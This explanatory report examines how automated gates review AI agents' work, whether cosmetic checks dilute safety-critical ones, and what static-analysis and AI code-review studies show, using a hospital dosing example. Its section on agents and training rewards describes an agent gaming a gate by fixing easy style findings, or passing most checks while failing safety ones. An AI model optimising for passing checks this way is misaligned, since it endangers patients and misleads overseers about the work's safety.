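# Separating Safety-Critical from Cosmetic Checks in the Automated Review of AI Agents' Work

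## What does an automated gate check in an AI agent's work?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It may write code, draft a document or propose an action such as a change to a live system. Before the work takes effect, it often has to pass an automated gate, where test results decide whether it may proceed. Each automated test is a check, and each report of a problem is a finding. Safety-critical checks look for faults that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Cosmetic checks look at form, such as layout or naming, where a failure does not change what the work does. A mixed gate runs both kinds and stops the work if any check fails. Few studies have directly compared mixing the two kinds with keeping them apart, so it is largely unsettled whether mixing does harm or separation would help.

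The best-documented gates are in software development. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a developer submits a change, reviewers comment on it, and the change either merges into the main code base or goes back for revision and another review. On platforms such as GitHub, the developer submits the change as a pull request, which others can inspect before it merges.

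AI agents now review code as well as write it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub and found that 8.8% had received at least one review from an AI tool. They recognised agents by the signatures agents leave, so the underlying counts are lower bounds, and the data exclude private code. Surveys of engineers suggest that the practice is more widespread inside companies. In the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, which Kerner (2026) covered in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it.

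### How checks produce findings

An automated gate usually receives the changed lines (the diff), a description of their purpose and some access to the surrounding code. A rule-based check compares this material with a fixed pattern. Linters, which look for stylistic lapses and simple programming errors, work this way, as do many security scanners. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* describes a common file format for the output of such tools, which separates rules from results. Each rule has an identifier, a description and a default severity level, and each result records a single finding with a message and the location of the suspect lines. GitHub fingerprints each result so that the same fault does not appear twice when the tool runs again.

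An AI reviewer has no such fixed list of patterns. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service for GitHub, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step tests their findings against the code's actual behaviour to remove false positives (reported faults that do not exist). The service then discards duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

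Judgements of this sort are less repeatable than a linter's. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the defects in past pull requests. They ran it three times on each task and discarded every task on which the runs disagreed. The two methods are also sometimes combined in practice. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), CodeRabbit's reviewer takes in the output of more than 25 linters and security scanners before it writes its comments, so a prose comment may have started as a linter's finding.

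### How findings become a decision

A blocking finding stops the work until someone resolves it or overrides it by deciding to proceed anyway, while an advisory finding only informs. Configuration largely determines which findings block. GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection* describes how an administrator picks a threshold for each tool. For ordinary alerts, the choices are none, errors, errors and warnings, or all; for security alerts, they range from none, through critical and high, to all. If the tool also reports style issues, an administrator who picks "all" creates a mixed gate, in which those issues can block the work too.

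Anthropic's reviewer always ends its check with a neutral result, so it never blocks a change by itself. It publishes a count of findings at each severity level, which a team can use in its own pipeline to block the change. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches, a code owner must still approve the change. GitHub has since loosened that requirement for its own tool. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count towards the number required for a merge. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths.

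Gates outside code review work similarly. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a system in which agents write programs to analyse live data and a verification agent checks each program's syntax, dependencies and output format. Errors stop a program from running, while warnings let it run with caveats. A rejected program can go back for another attempt, with the findings attached.

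Thresholds of this kind are based on severity, which is how bad the consequence would be if a finding is right and nobody acts on it. GitHub has a separate field for certainty, the chance that the finding is right. This field is called precision and records how often a rule's results are true. (Precision generally means the share of findings that are right; recall is the share of real faults that the checks find.) For example, a line-length check is almost never wrong, but its findings almost never matter, while a check for two processes that interfere with each other may be wrong half the time and its findings still be worth reviewing.

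More serious findings can be less reliable. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional faults as invalid (false, redundant or out of scope), compared with 25.1% of those about maintainability. A gate based only on severity will therefore block some work because of doubtful findings. Developers also leave some correct findings unaddressed, and researchers use the term "effective false positive" for any finding, right or wrong, on which the developer takes no positive action.

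### The range from dangerous to cosmetic

Faults range from safety-critical to cosmetic. In between are maintainability faults, such as duplicated logic or a confusing structure, which don't affect how the code behaves now but make a later mistake more likely. For example, a variable called "dose_mg" might hold micrograms. The program may run correctly for years, until someone edits it and assumes the value is in milligrams.

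How much of review falls in the middle depends on who defines the categories. Beller and colleagues, cited in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025), found that 75% of review comments concerned maintainability and 25% functional faults. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorts 18,000 reviews into six themes and finds a very different balance, with 44.4% of human comments concerning correctness and reliability, 19.1% security, and 19.2% code quality and maintainability. On pull requests by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that CodeRabbit labelled 42.0% of its own comments as potential issues, 35.0% as refactoring suggestions and 7.8% as nitpicks, though they decline to treat the labels as a scale of severity.

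That caution is sensible, because the kind of fault does not determine its severity. Zheng and colleagues record the two separately for every defect in their test set, and *CR-Bench* (2026), another test set for AI reviewers, labels a bug's root cause, impact and severity separately. Severity depends largely on context. Anthropic illustrates its severity levels with a function that silently returns 0 when its input is malformed, and classes the fault as a nit, a minor issue that should not block. The function appears to read the expiry time of a login session. If it read a patient's weight for a dose calculation, the same fault would arguably be safety-critical.

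Teams have to set severity levels that suit their own context. Anthropic lets each team redefine what counts as important, and its sample instructions for a backend service rate style, naming and refactoring suggestions "Nit at most". A tier is a group of checks that a team treats alike because of their severity. Formal severity schemes, common in security tools, assign levels in a more standardised way.

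### A worked example: the drug-dosing service

Suppose a coding agent maintains a hospital's drug-dosing service, which calculates doses from prescriptions and patients' details. An automated gate runs 43 checks on each change the agent proposes. Three are safety-critical and test whether the maximum dose still applies, whether units convert correctly and whether the dose is matched to the right patient. The other 40 are cosmetic and cover things such as line length, variable names and import order. A mixed gate blocks the change if any of the 43 checks fails, while a safety gate blocks it only if one of the three safety-critical checks fails. The figures that follow are illustrative.

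This calculation assumes that each check fires on 2% of the changes that contain no dangerous fault, independently of the other checks. When a safety-critical check fires on such a change, the finding is a false positive. A cosmetic check may be correct, for example about a badly chosen name, but it still blocks a change that would have done no harm. A change without a dangerous fault passes all 43 checks with probability 0.98^43, or about 0.42, so the mixed gate blocks about 58% of such changes. The safety gate, with 3 checks, blocks 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%.

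Now let 10 changes in every 1,000 be dangerous, and let the safety-critical checks catch 90% of those.

| Per 1,000 changes | Mixed gate (43 checks) | Safety gate (3 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, no dangerous fault (of 990) | 575 | 58 |
| Blocked, dangerous (of 10) | 9.6 | 9 |
| Dangerous share of blocked changes | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 7 |

At five minutes per blocked change, a reviewer would spend about 49 hours on the mixed gate's blocks and under 6 hours on the safety gate's. The mixed gate stops slightly more dangerous changes, because the safety-critical checks miss one in ten, and each missed change has a 55% chance of triggering at least one of the 40 cosmetic checks. This gain is weak because the cosmetic check flags something unrelated to the danger, such as a line break. The agent fixes the line break, and the dangerous change then passes unless somebody happened to look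 at the rest of it.

In reality, findings are not independent, as assumed above, but cluster, since a large, untidy change will trip many checks at once. If all 43 checks fired on the same 2% of changes, the mixed gate would block 2% of the changes without a dangerous fault, the same as the safety gate, so separating the checks would not reduce blocking. If no two checks ever fired on the same change, the mixed gate would block 86%. The result also depends on the 2% rate. If the agent ran an automatic formatter first and each cosmetic check then fired on 0.5% of changes, the mixed gate would block about 23%. Whether or not findings cluster, at a 2% rate the 43 checks produce an average of 0.86 findings per change, and 40 in every 43 findings are cosmetic.

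Two other dependencies matter more for safety. First, untidy changes may be dangerous more often than tidy ones. A cosmetic finding would then be some evidence of danger, which would support mixed gates. Second, the 90% catch rate may be too high when one AI system checks another's work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that AI authors and reviewers may share failure modes if they rely on related models, training sources, prompts or tools, though their data could not test this.

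### Three readers and three suspected harms

Whether the excess blocks do any damage depends on who or what uses the findings, which could be a person who approves the work, an agent that repairs it, or a training process that rewards it.

Cosmetic checks may weaken human review in two ways. A reviewer who spends time on 40 of them has less attention for the three checks that could prevent an overdose, and someone who has dismissed dozens of harmless blocks may get into the habit and dismiss the next without reading it. The conditions for both seem to be present. Kerner reports that 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, 93% of whom had seen an AI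 review bot comment on pull requests they review. Of those who answered the relevant question, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

Newman and colleagues attribute this strain to factors such as the number and size of pull requests and pressure to work faster. They did not test whether trivial findings add to it, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. Of those they asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and one reason interviewees gave was that AI tools now clear away low-level faults. Cosmetic checks may therefore save reviewers' attention, as long as something other than the reviewer deals with the results.

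Increasingly, an agent responds to the gate's findings. Anthropic offers an option that applies a review's findings directly to the code, and Rossiello and Subramanian's rejected programs also return to an agent. An agent does not tire as a person does, but it may still put its effort in the wrong place. This is the third suspected harm, misdirected optimisation. If an agent is told to get through the gate, renaming a variable and correcting a dose limit each remove one obstacle, and renaming the variable is easier. Anthropic suggests a rule for repeat reviews that suppresses new nits after the first round, so that a one-line fix does not reach "round seven on style alone". It also warns that a long file of review instructions dilutes the rules that matter most, so dilution may affect AI reviewers too. Both points are practical advice from a vendor, given without measurements.

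Developers can use check results as a numerical reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. Much then depends on aggregation, the rule that turns many results into one score or decision. The mixed gate blocks the work if any check fails. A reward that adds up passes allows compensation, in which passing some checks makes up for failing others. Under such a reward, an agent that fails all three of the dosing service's safety-critical checks and passes the 40 cosmetic ones scores 40 out of 43, or 93%, while an agent that gets every dose right but ignores the style guide scores 7%.

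## When do developers stop acting on static-analysis findings?

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and reports places that match known patterns of error or poor style. It can flag a possible division by zero or a variable name that breaks the team's convention. Developers have long received both kinds of finding from the same tools, so research on how they respond is a close precedent for how a mixed gate affects human reviewers.

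Developers can stop acting on findings because the findings are wrong, or because they are right but too unimportant to act on. These causes are often confused, but they need different remedies. Removing cosmetic checks from the gate does not fix a safety-critical check that is usually wrong, and a more accurate tool will still report every badly named variable.

### Wrong findings and unimportant ones

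In *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues (2007) separated the two causes. They ran FindBugs, an open-source tool with nearly 300 error patterns for Java programs, on Sun's official release of Java 6. They then assessed by hand 379 findings that the tool classed as high- or medium-priority correctness problems.

| Rule | Findings | Wrong | Trivial | Some impact | Serious |
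|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 379 | 5 | 160 | 176 | 38 |
| Checks for a null value after already using it | 54 | 0 | 32 | 20 | 2 |
| May use a null value | 48 | 2 | 14 | 28 | 4 |
| Reads a field that nothing ever sets | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifts an integer by an impossible amount | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only 5 findings came from faulty analysis. The 160 trivial ones either had little or no effect on the program or described situations that could not arise. In one, the code tests whether a byte is greater than 128, which is never true in Java, but another test on the same line already catches the cases the programmer intended. Fixing the first test would make the code clearer without changing what it does.

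These findings all came from the tool's correctness category, yet over 40% were trivial. The most frequent rule produced 32 trivial findings and 2 serious ones, so a team that assigns whole rules to tiers will misplace some findings. The researchers classified the findings themselves and accept that other reviewers would have classified them slightly differently.

Developers may leave a finding unfixed even when it is correct and important. Ayewah and colleagues also examined 1,127 findings in Google's Java code and judged 193 impossible and 127 trivial. Developers fixed 518 of the other 807 and left 289 open, although two engineers were screening the findings to decide which to report to developers. The open faults had been in the code for nine months on average, and the fixed ones for five. The researchers believed developers hesitated to change old code because it might soon be retired,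 its author might have moved on, and it had run for a long time without visible trouble.

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on FindBugs findings. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), they reviewed 3,954 findings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. The article's explanation is that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. It doesn't report how many of the unfixed findings were wrong, so we can't tell from these figures how many went unfixed for that reason and how many because they were unimportant.

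### What developers complain about

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. Most also ran a tool during the interview and explained aloud what they were doing.

All 20 developers interviewed thought static analysis worthwhile, but 19 complained that results were hard to understand, 17 that tools were hard to adapt to their needs, 15 that the tools fitted badly into their work, and 14 about the output itself. The complaints about output covered both false positives and the number of findings, so that count does not show whether the findings were wrong or just unimportant. One participant said that sifting through so many warnings made him want to "forget this". Another objected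 that the list did not put what mattered to him first. Such a small set of interviews can identify reasons why developers neglect findings, but not how common each reason is.

A survey at Microsoft gives a better idea of their relative importance. *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports 375 replies from 2,000 randomly chosen developers. Respondents ranked up to five pain points, each of which scored one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The highest score went to unwanted checks that are on by default, such as rules that enforce a naming convention or flag spelling mistakes in comments. Unclear messages came second and false positives third.

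In this survey, unwanted checks, many of them cosmetic, annoyed developers more than wrong findings did. But annoyance rarely made developers give up static analysis. Only 9% said they had used it and then stopped, and many of those gave reasons unrelated to the findings, such as a change of team or of team policy.

Christakis and Bird also compared the types of fault developers wanted tools to detect with the causes of 256 urgent incidents in 17 Microsoft services. Reliability errors caused 65% of the incidents and style caused none. Developers had ranked style eleventh of 13 fault types, which matches the incident data, but they had ranked reliability only ninth. A team that sets severity levels by asking its developers what they care about could therefore rate some dangerous checks too low.

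### How Google decides which checks may speak up

Google tried three times between 2006 and 2011 to make FindBugs part of its developers' routine. The last attempt, which posted findings as comments in code review, ended partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool. In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) describe the system that replaced FindBugs. The Tricorder system runs many separate analysers, each with one or more checks, and posts their findings in code review.

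Sadowski and colleagues judge checks by their effective false positives, the findings that developers choose not to act on. A correct finding counts if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, while a wrong finding that prompts the developer to make the code clearer does not. They deliberately group wrong and unimportant findings together because the measure is only meant to show whether a finding was worth showing to the developer. A later Google chapter on static analysis justifies this by arguing that correct but unimportant warnings "provoke the same reaction" as false ones.

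A new check has to meet four criteria before it appears in code review:

- Developers can easily understand the problem and see how to fix it.
- Fewer than 10% of its findings are effective false positives. The Tricorder team estimates this by running the check on existing code and inspecting a sample by hand.
- The problem could have a significant impact.
- The problem occurs often enough to notice, but not so often that it is evidently harmless.

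Tricorder counts developers' clicks on each analyser's findings. Anyone in the review can mark a finding "not useful", a reviewer can click "please fix", and the author of the change can apply a suggested fix. The not-useful rate is the share of these clicks that are "not useful", so 12 "not useful" clicks, 70 "please fix" clicks and 18 applied fixes give a rate of 12%. A rate of 10% or more put an analyser on probation, during which its author had to show progress, and above 25% the Tricorder team could switch it off at once. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that by 2018 the team was disabling analysers above 10% until their authors had improved them, though it rarely had to remove one permanently. The article describes the 10% limit as initially a somewhat arbitrary choice.

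Checks that break the build, meaning the program will not compile until someone fixes the problem, face a stricter limit on effective false positives, whose rate must be practically zero. They may report only correctness faults, never style or best practice, and the fix should be easy and preferably automatic. Before switching on such a check, Google's engineers fix every instance of the fault in the code base. Google also tries to avoid advisory compiler warnings, because its developers ignored them. Each check either breaks the build, appears in code review or stays hidden.

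Google keeps cosmetic checks out of its strictest gate and puts them in code review, where developers expect comments on readability. The exception is formatting, which a gate checks before a change enters the code base. Automatic formatters can correct the layout, so fixing a blocked change presumably takes developers little time.

Sadowski and colleagues also dropped severity ratings from Tricorder. When a finding was minor, the team improved the check, removed it or made it optional for each project, rather than showing the finding with a low rating.

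These rules give more weight to the certainty of a finding than to the severity of the fault. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that many serious faults don't qualify for build-breaking checks because no tool can detect them reliably enough or fix them mechanically. A developer may therefore dismiss a finding about a serious fault, while a minor but certain error stops the build. This works for Google because it can replace faulty server software quickly and cheaply. Replacing a hospital's dosing software would not undo an overdose, so its team might reasonably let a maximum-dose check block changes even if half of its findings were wrong. The article notes that developers of medical devices and aircraft may need other tools and procedures.

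The click data also measure less than the definition covers, because a developer who ignores a finding without clicking anything does not affect the rate. In 2015 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, which drew 716 "please fix" clicks and 48 "not useful" clicks. Most findings never appeared in the review because they concerned lines the developer had not changed, and Google could not measure how many of the others anyone read. The overall not-useful rate of about 5% is therefore the share of responses that were objections, and the share of findings that developers ignored could be much higher.

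### Fix rate and its weaknesses

*Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues at Amazon, measures how developers respond to findings by what they changed in the code rather than what they clicked. It counts a rule as fixed in a code review if the rule produced findings on some version of the change and none on the version that the developer merged. If the developer resolves three findings out of four, the rule counts as not fixed. A rule's fix rate is the share of reviews with findings from that rule in which developers fixed them all.

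A weakness of using fix rates to judge checks is that the rates depend partly on how easy the findings are to fix. Developers usually remove a password written into the code, because that takes little effort and there is hardly ever a reason to keep it. They replace a weak encryption algorithm less often, because other programs may depend on it and have to change at the same time. A team that discarded checks with low fix rates could lose some that find serious faults.

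A check's fix rate can also fall because the check is working. Luo and colleagues followed five rules for up to a year. One flags code that opens files without closing them. Of the 246 developers who received this finding, 142 fixed it in the same review, a fix rate of 58%. Sixty-two of the 246 later changed relevant code again: 48 wrote it correctly from the start, 4 received a finding and fixed it, and 10 received one and left it. The fix rate in this second round was 4 out of 14, or 29%, although 52 of the 62 developers ended up with correct code. Developers who accept a rule stop triggering it, so a growing share of the findings go to developers who disagree with it. The fix rates of all five rules soon settled at around 20%. The numbers are small, and the researchers do not present them as statistically significant.

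A low fix rate may also be unrelated to whether the findings are correct or important. Luo and colleagues cite Facebook's own tool, which had a fix rate of about 20% when developers received findings separately from their current work and over 70% when the same findings appeared during code review. Some developers also postpone a fix to a later change, which Amazon's measure counts as neglect.

The dataset in *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) labels every finding that developers left unaddressed as non-actionable, whatever the reason. These labels don't distinguish wrong findings from those that were unimportant or that nobody saw. A model trained on them to hide non-actionable findings might also hide serious faults that developers had overlooked.

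### What developers suppress

Developers leave a written record of some of the findings they don't act on. Many tools let them suppress a finding, usually with a comment in the code that stops the tool from reporting it again, and 46% of the respondents to Christakis and Bird's survey did this in some way. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Of these, 35.5% involved naming and style conventions, 10.4% involved errors that could appear when the program runs, and 0.5% involved security.

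The figures do not include how many findings of each kind developers received, so they do not show that developers dismiss cosmetic findings and heed dangerous ones. If the tool seldom reported security faults, developers had few to suppress.

Hu and colleagues looked for the reasons developers suppressed findings in the projects' histories, in replies from 11 developers and in reports by software-engineering students. Common reasons included false positives, poorly configured tools, misleading messages and local conventions that differed from the tool's defaults. This evidence can distinguish wrong findings from unwanted ones, but only for the minority of suppressions whose reasons someone had explained or the researchers could reconstruct.

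Suppressions can also outlast their purpose. In the ten projects studied in detail, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid anything, often because someone had since fixed the code. Among 1,537 suppression histories, 59 suppressions may have hidden at least 184 later findings that developers might never have seen. Most of these 59 applied to a whole file. However, each suppression in this study covers one kind of finding, so a comment that silences a naming rule will not silence a security rule. Microsoft (2025) has since improved how its C++ analysis tool tracks suppressions and records the reasons for them.

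Dismissing a finding is sometimes the right decision. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which presents an agent that repairs static-analysis findings, gives the example of a tool that reports a field as unused and recommends deleting it. The program needs the field, so deleting it breaks the code. To avoid introducing such faults, the agent first judges whether a finding should be repaired.

### When developers put up with false positives

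Developers differ in how many false positives they will tolerate. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 90% would accept a tool with 5% false positives, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. When they had to choose, 50.7% preferred a tool that finds more real faults but reports more false positives, and 49.3% preferred one that reports fewer false positives but misses some real faults. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) gives his personal impression that developers on various projects were working through large numbers of false reports in case any were real.

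The false-positive rate at the Chinese technology company Tencent far exceeds the limits in the Microsoft survey. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate there that scans every change for faults. A developer inspects each finding, which takes about ten minutes, and a second person checks any verdict that a finding is false. Of the 433 findings the researchers collected from Tencent's advertising software, 328 (76%) were false positives. The share was above 90% when counting records they had to discard for lack of information.

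All 433 findings concerned faults that can crash a program or corrupt its results: the use of a null value, access outside the bounds of a list, and division by zero. This fits the idea that people will put up with many wrong findings if any of them could be serious, which would favour a separate gate for safety-critical checks. But Tencent requires the inspections, so the fact that they happen is weak evidence that people do them carefully. The researchers double-checked the recorded verdicts and found no errors, but their account of the process comes from interviews with five people.

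Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could help separate real faults from false positives. The best method used static analysis to work out the conditions under which a fault could occur, then had a language model judge whether those conditions could ever be met. With four models released in 2024 and 2025, it removed between 94% and 98% of the false positives and kept between 75% and 88% of the real faults.

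If the filter used Claude Opus 4, the model with the highest recall, a reviewer would read about 112 findings instead of 433, which at ten minutes each would take roughly 19 hours instead of 72. The filter would also discard about 13 of the 105 real faults. Du and colleagues suggest that such a filter could replace at least one round of manual review. For safety-critical checks, that would be a poor trade unless a person still read the rejected findings, perhaps after the others. The filter addresses only one cause of neglect, since it checks whether a fault is real and not whether it matters.

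### Does neglect spread to serious findings?

None of these studies shows that trivial findings lead developers to ignore serious ones, because none compared how developers respond to the same serious findings with and without trivial ones beside them.

People with long experience of these tools believe that developers who start ignoring some findings come to ignore others too. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* warns that developers stop trusting a tool and acting on its findings when wrong or minor ones take up their time. This warning is informed by experience, but Google improved the timing, accuracy and messages of its checks while it was removing unimportant ones, so its success with Tricorder cannot be credited to any one of these changes.

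Sadowski and colleagues report one case in which developers' neglect spread from some findings to others. A C++ style checker was mistakenly also running on files in a related language, Objective-C. Objective-C developers responded by hiding all style findings, including any that were correct. However, they were reacting to wrong findings rather than trivial ones, and they hid only style findings.

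Other figures from Tricorder suggest that developers can distinguish the two kinds. In 2014 its style checks produced about 85% of all findings, and 18,675 people asked for a fix to at least one of them, while 8,316 marked at least one as not useful. For Error Prone, which looks for likely bugs in Java code, the numbers were 2,638 and 206. Relative to fix requests, objections were much rarer for Error Prone, even though style findings far outnumbered its own. This is weak evidence, since the same person can appear in both counts and a developer who silently ignored a bug appears in neither. Tricorder's findings were also mostly advisory, so developers could easily skip the trivial ones.

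In a survey of 56 developers reported in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), 71% said they attend to different categories of finding depending on whether they are writing code, reviewing it or dealing with the automated build. Developers have less choice about which findings to address when a check can block their work. The paper cites earlier work by Zampetti and colleagues, who found that when static analysis makes a build fail, the usual cause is a breach of coding standards.

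## Do minor findings crowd out serious ones in AI code review?

An AI reviewer's minor findings could distract the people who read its comments. The model could also miss a serious fault because it has many things to look for. None of the available studies of AI review or static analysis varied the number of minor findings while keeping the serious ones the same.

### Where people look after an AI has reviewed the code

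*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, all with industry experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 small Java and Python programs, and the developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote this third review, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developers that a machine had produced it.

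| Average per review | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it listed. (This is presumably the average of the percentages for individual reviews, since 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%.) GPT-4 named 42% of the planted faults on average, and these developers added few of the others. Their median for planted faults found was the same as that of developers who had no help.

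The supplied reviews also affected where developers looked. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's review, and their choice of lines varied more. Subtracting the kept issues from the totals leaves about 4.7 issues that developers added themselves when they had GPT-4's review, and 7.7 when they had no help. Some of this drop is harmless, because developers don't need to write down an issue that is already in the supplied review.

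The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted faults averaged 2.2, while GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. It did report that some fairly clear code might benefit from comments.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review led developers to find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. "High-severity" here means the planted faults, and about two thirds of those in the Python programs and over three quarters in the Java programs concerned maintainability. The two raters' agreement was modest (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With 24 reviews per condition, the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted fault was almost exactly zero, but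 the margin of error ranges from roughly halving those odds to doubling them.

The experiment is out of date as a measure of what AI reviewers can find. Its result about attention may stay valid longer, because developers also concentrated on the listed places when the list was complete. If people concentrate on the places a review lists, they are less likely to find the faults it leaves out. A better model leaves out fewer faults, but those are probably the harder ones, where a second reviewer would be most useful.

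We cannot tell from the experiment whether the minor issues in GPT-4's review caused the harm. That review was longer than the complete one and also missed more than half of the planted faults, and either could explain why developers found no more of them. The complete review is closest to what a gate with only important checks would produce, and developers who had it took no less time than those with GPT-4's longer list. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

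Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI review only after they have finished their own, but common practice is different. For AI-written pull requests on GitHub with usable timestamps, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found a median time to the first AI review of 1.2 minutes when one company's product reviewed another's work and 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own work. A person who opens the pull request later will usually find the AI's comments already there.

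### Which comments developers act on

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI agents left in 341 open-source Python projects. The share of comments marked as resolved was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers also used a language model to sort the comments by subject. Totals calculated from their figures show that developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional faults and 74% of those about maintainability, which includes naming, layout and documentation. Developers responded slightly more often to the less serious kind.

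Ease of fixing is part of the reason, as it is with static-analysis findings. Some comments include an edit that the developer can apply directly, and including one was the strongest predictor of a response. About 67% of maintainability comments had such an edit, compared with 42% of functional ones.

| Share of comments acted on | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made edit | 74.4% | 76.1% |
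| Without one | 61.3% | 67.0% |

If functional comments had included edits as often as maintainability comments did, developers responding at the rates in the table would have acted on about 70% of them, closing roughly half of the gap. Length may also matter for functional comments. Those that developers acted on averaged 966 characters, compared with 1,240 for those they did not. Length made practically no difference for maintainability comments.

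One weakness of these figures is that a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by reading developers' replies to CodeRabbit. Developers accepted functional and maintainability comments at about the same rate (36.5% and 35.8%), but the two kinds failed for different reasons. Functional comments were more often wrong, while maintainability comments more often clashed with what the developer intended or preferred (31.6%, compared with 21.1% of functional comments).

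The acceptance rate is about half that in Cynthia and colleagues' study, probably because of how each study selected comments. Lin and colleagues included only comments that drew a reply, 9% of the 332,693 CodeRabbit posted in the chosen projects. Developers who object to a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can simply fix the code. CodeRabbit's true acceptance rate could therefore be much higher, or it could be lower if most of the unanswered comments went unread.

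It is hard to tell how often developers ignore a comment because it is trivial, since only 7% of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data received any reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 112 the developer defended a deliberate design choice, in 67 the suggestion was wrong, and in only 11 the developer dismissed the suggestion as having little value. But few people bother to explain that a comment is not worth their time, so trivial comments are probably much more common among the unanswered 93%.

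### Does a pile of minor comments lead to neglect?

If minor comments crowd out serious ones, developers should act on a serious comment less often when more minor ones surround it. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues report this comparison, although their data are well suited to it. Their results allow two rougher comparisons, which suggest opposite answers.

Cursor and Codex concentrate on functional faults, which made up about 88% of their resolved comments. Copilot's comments are more mixed, and functional faults made up only 18% of those resolved. Copilot still has the highest resolution rate, whereas we would expect it to have the lowest if mixed comments led developers to stop listening. However, easy comments about documentation and layout raise its overall rate, and the published figures do not give a separate rate for its functional comments. The agents also work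 in different projects and may differ in how often they are right.

The other comparison is over the 25 months after CodeRabbit's release, when the functional share of its comments rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month and the share that developers accepted rose by about 0.5. Both increases are consistent with fewer minor comments making developers more receptive. But CodeRabbit also changed its underlying models during this period, and better models would have raised acceptance anyway.

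A typical change gets fairly few comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted comments on AI-written pull requests by four AI reviewers, and the averages ranged from 0.9 to 8.1 per pull request. For each of the five coding agents they compared, nitpicks made up at most 20.5% of CodeRabbit's comments. A developer with two or three comments to read is unlikely to overlook a serious one because another is trivial. Crowding out is more plausible on the minority of changes that get many comments, or where several tools comment at once. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not record which comments developers acted on, so their data can't show whether minor comments crowd out serious ones.

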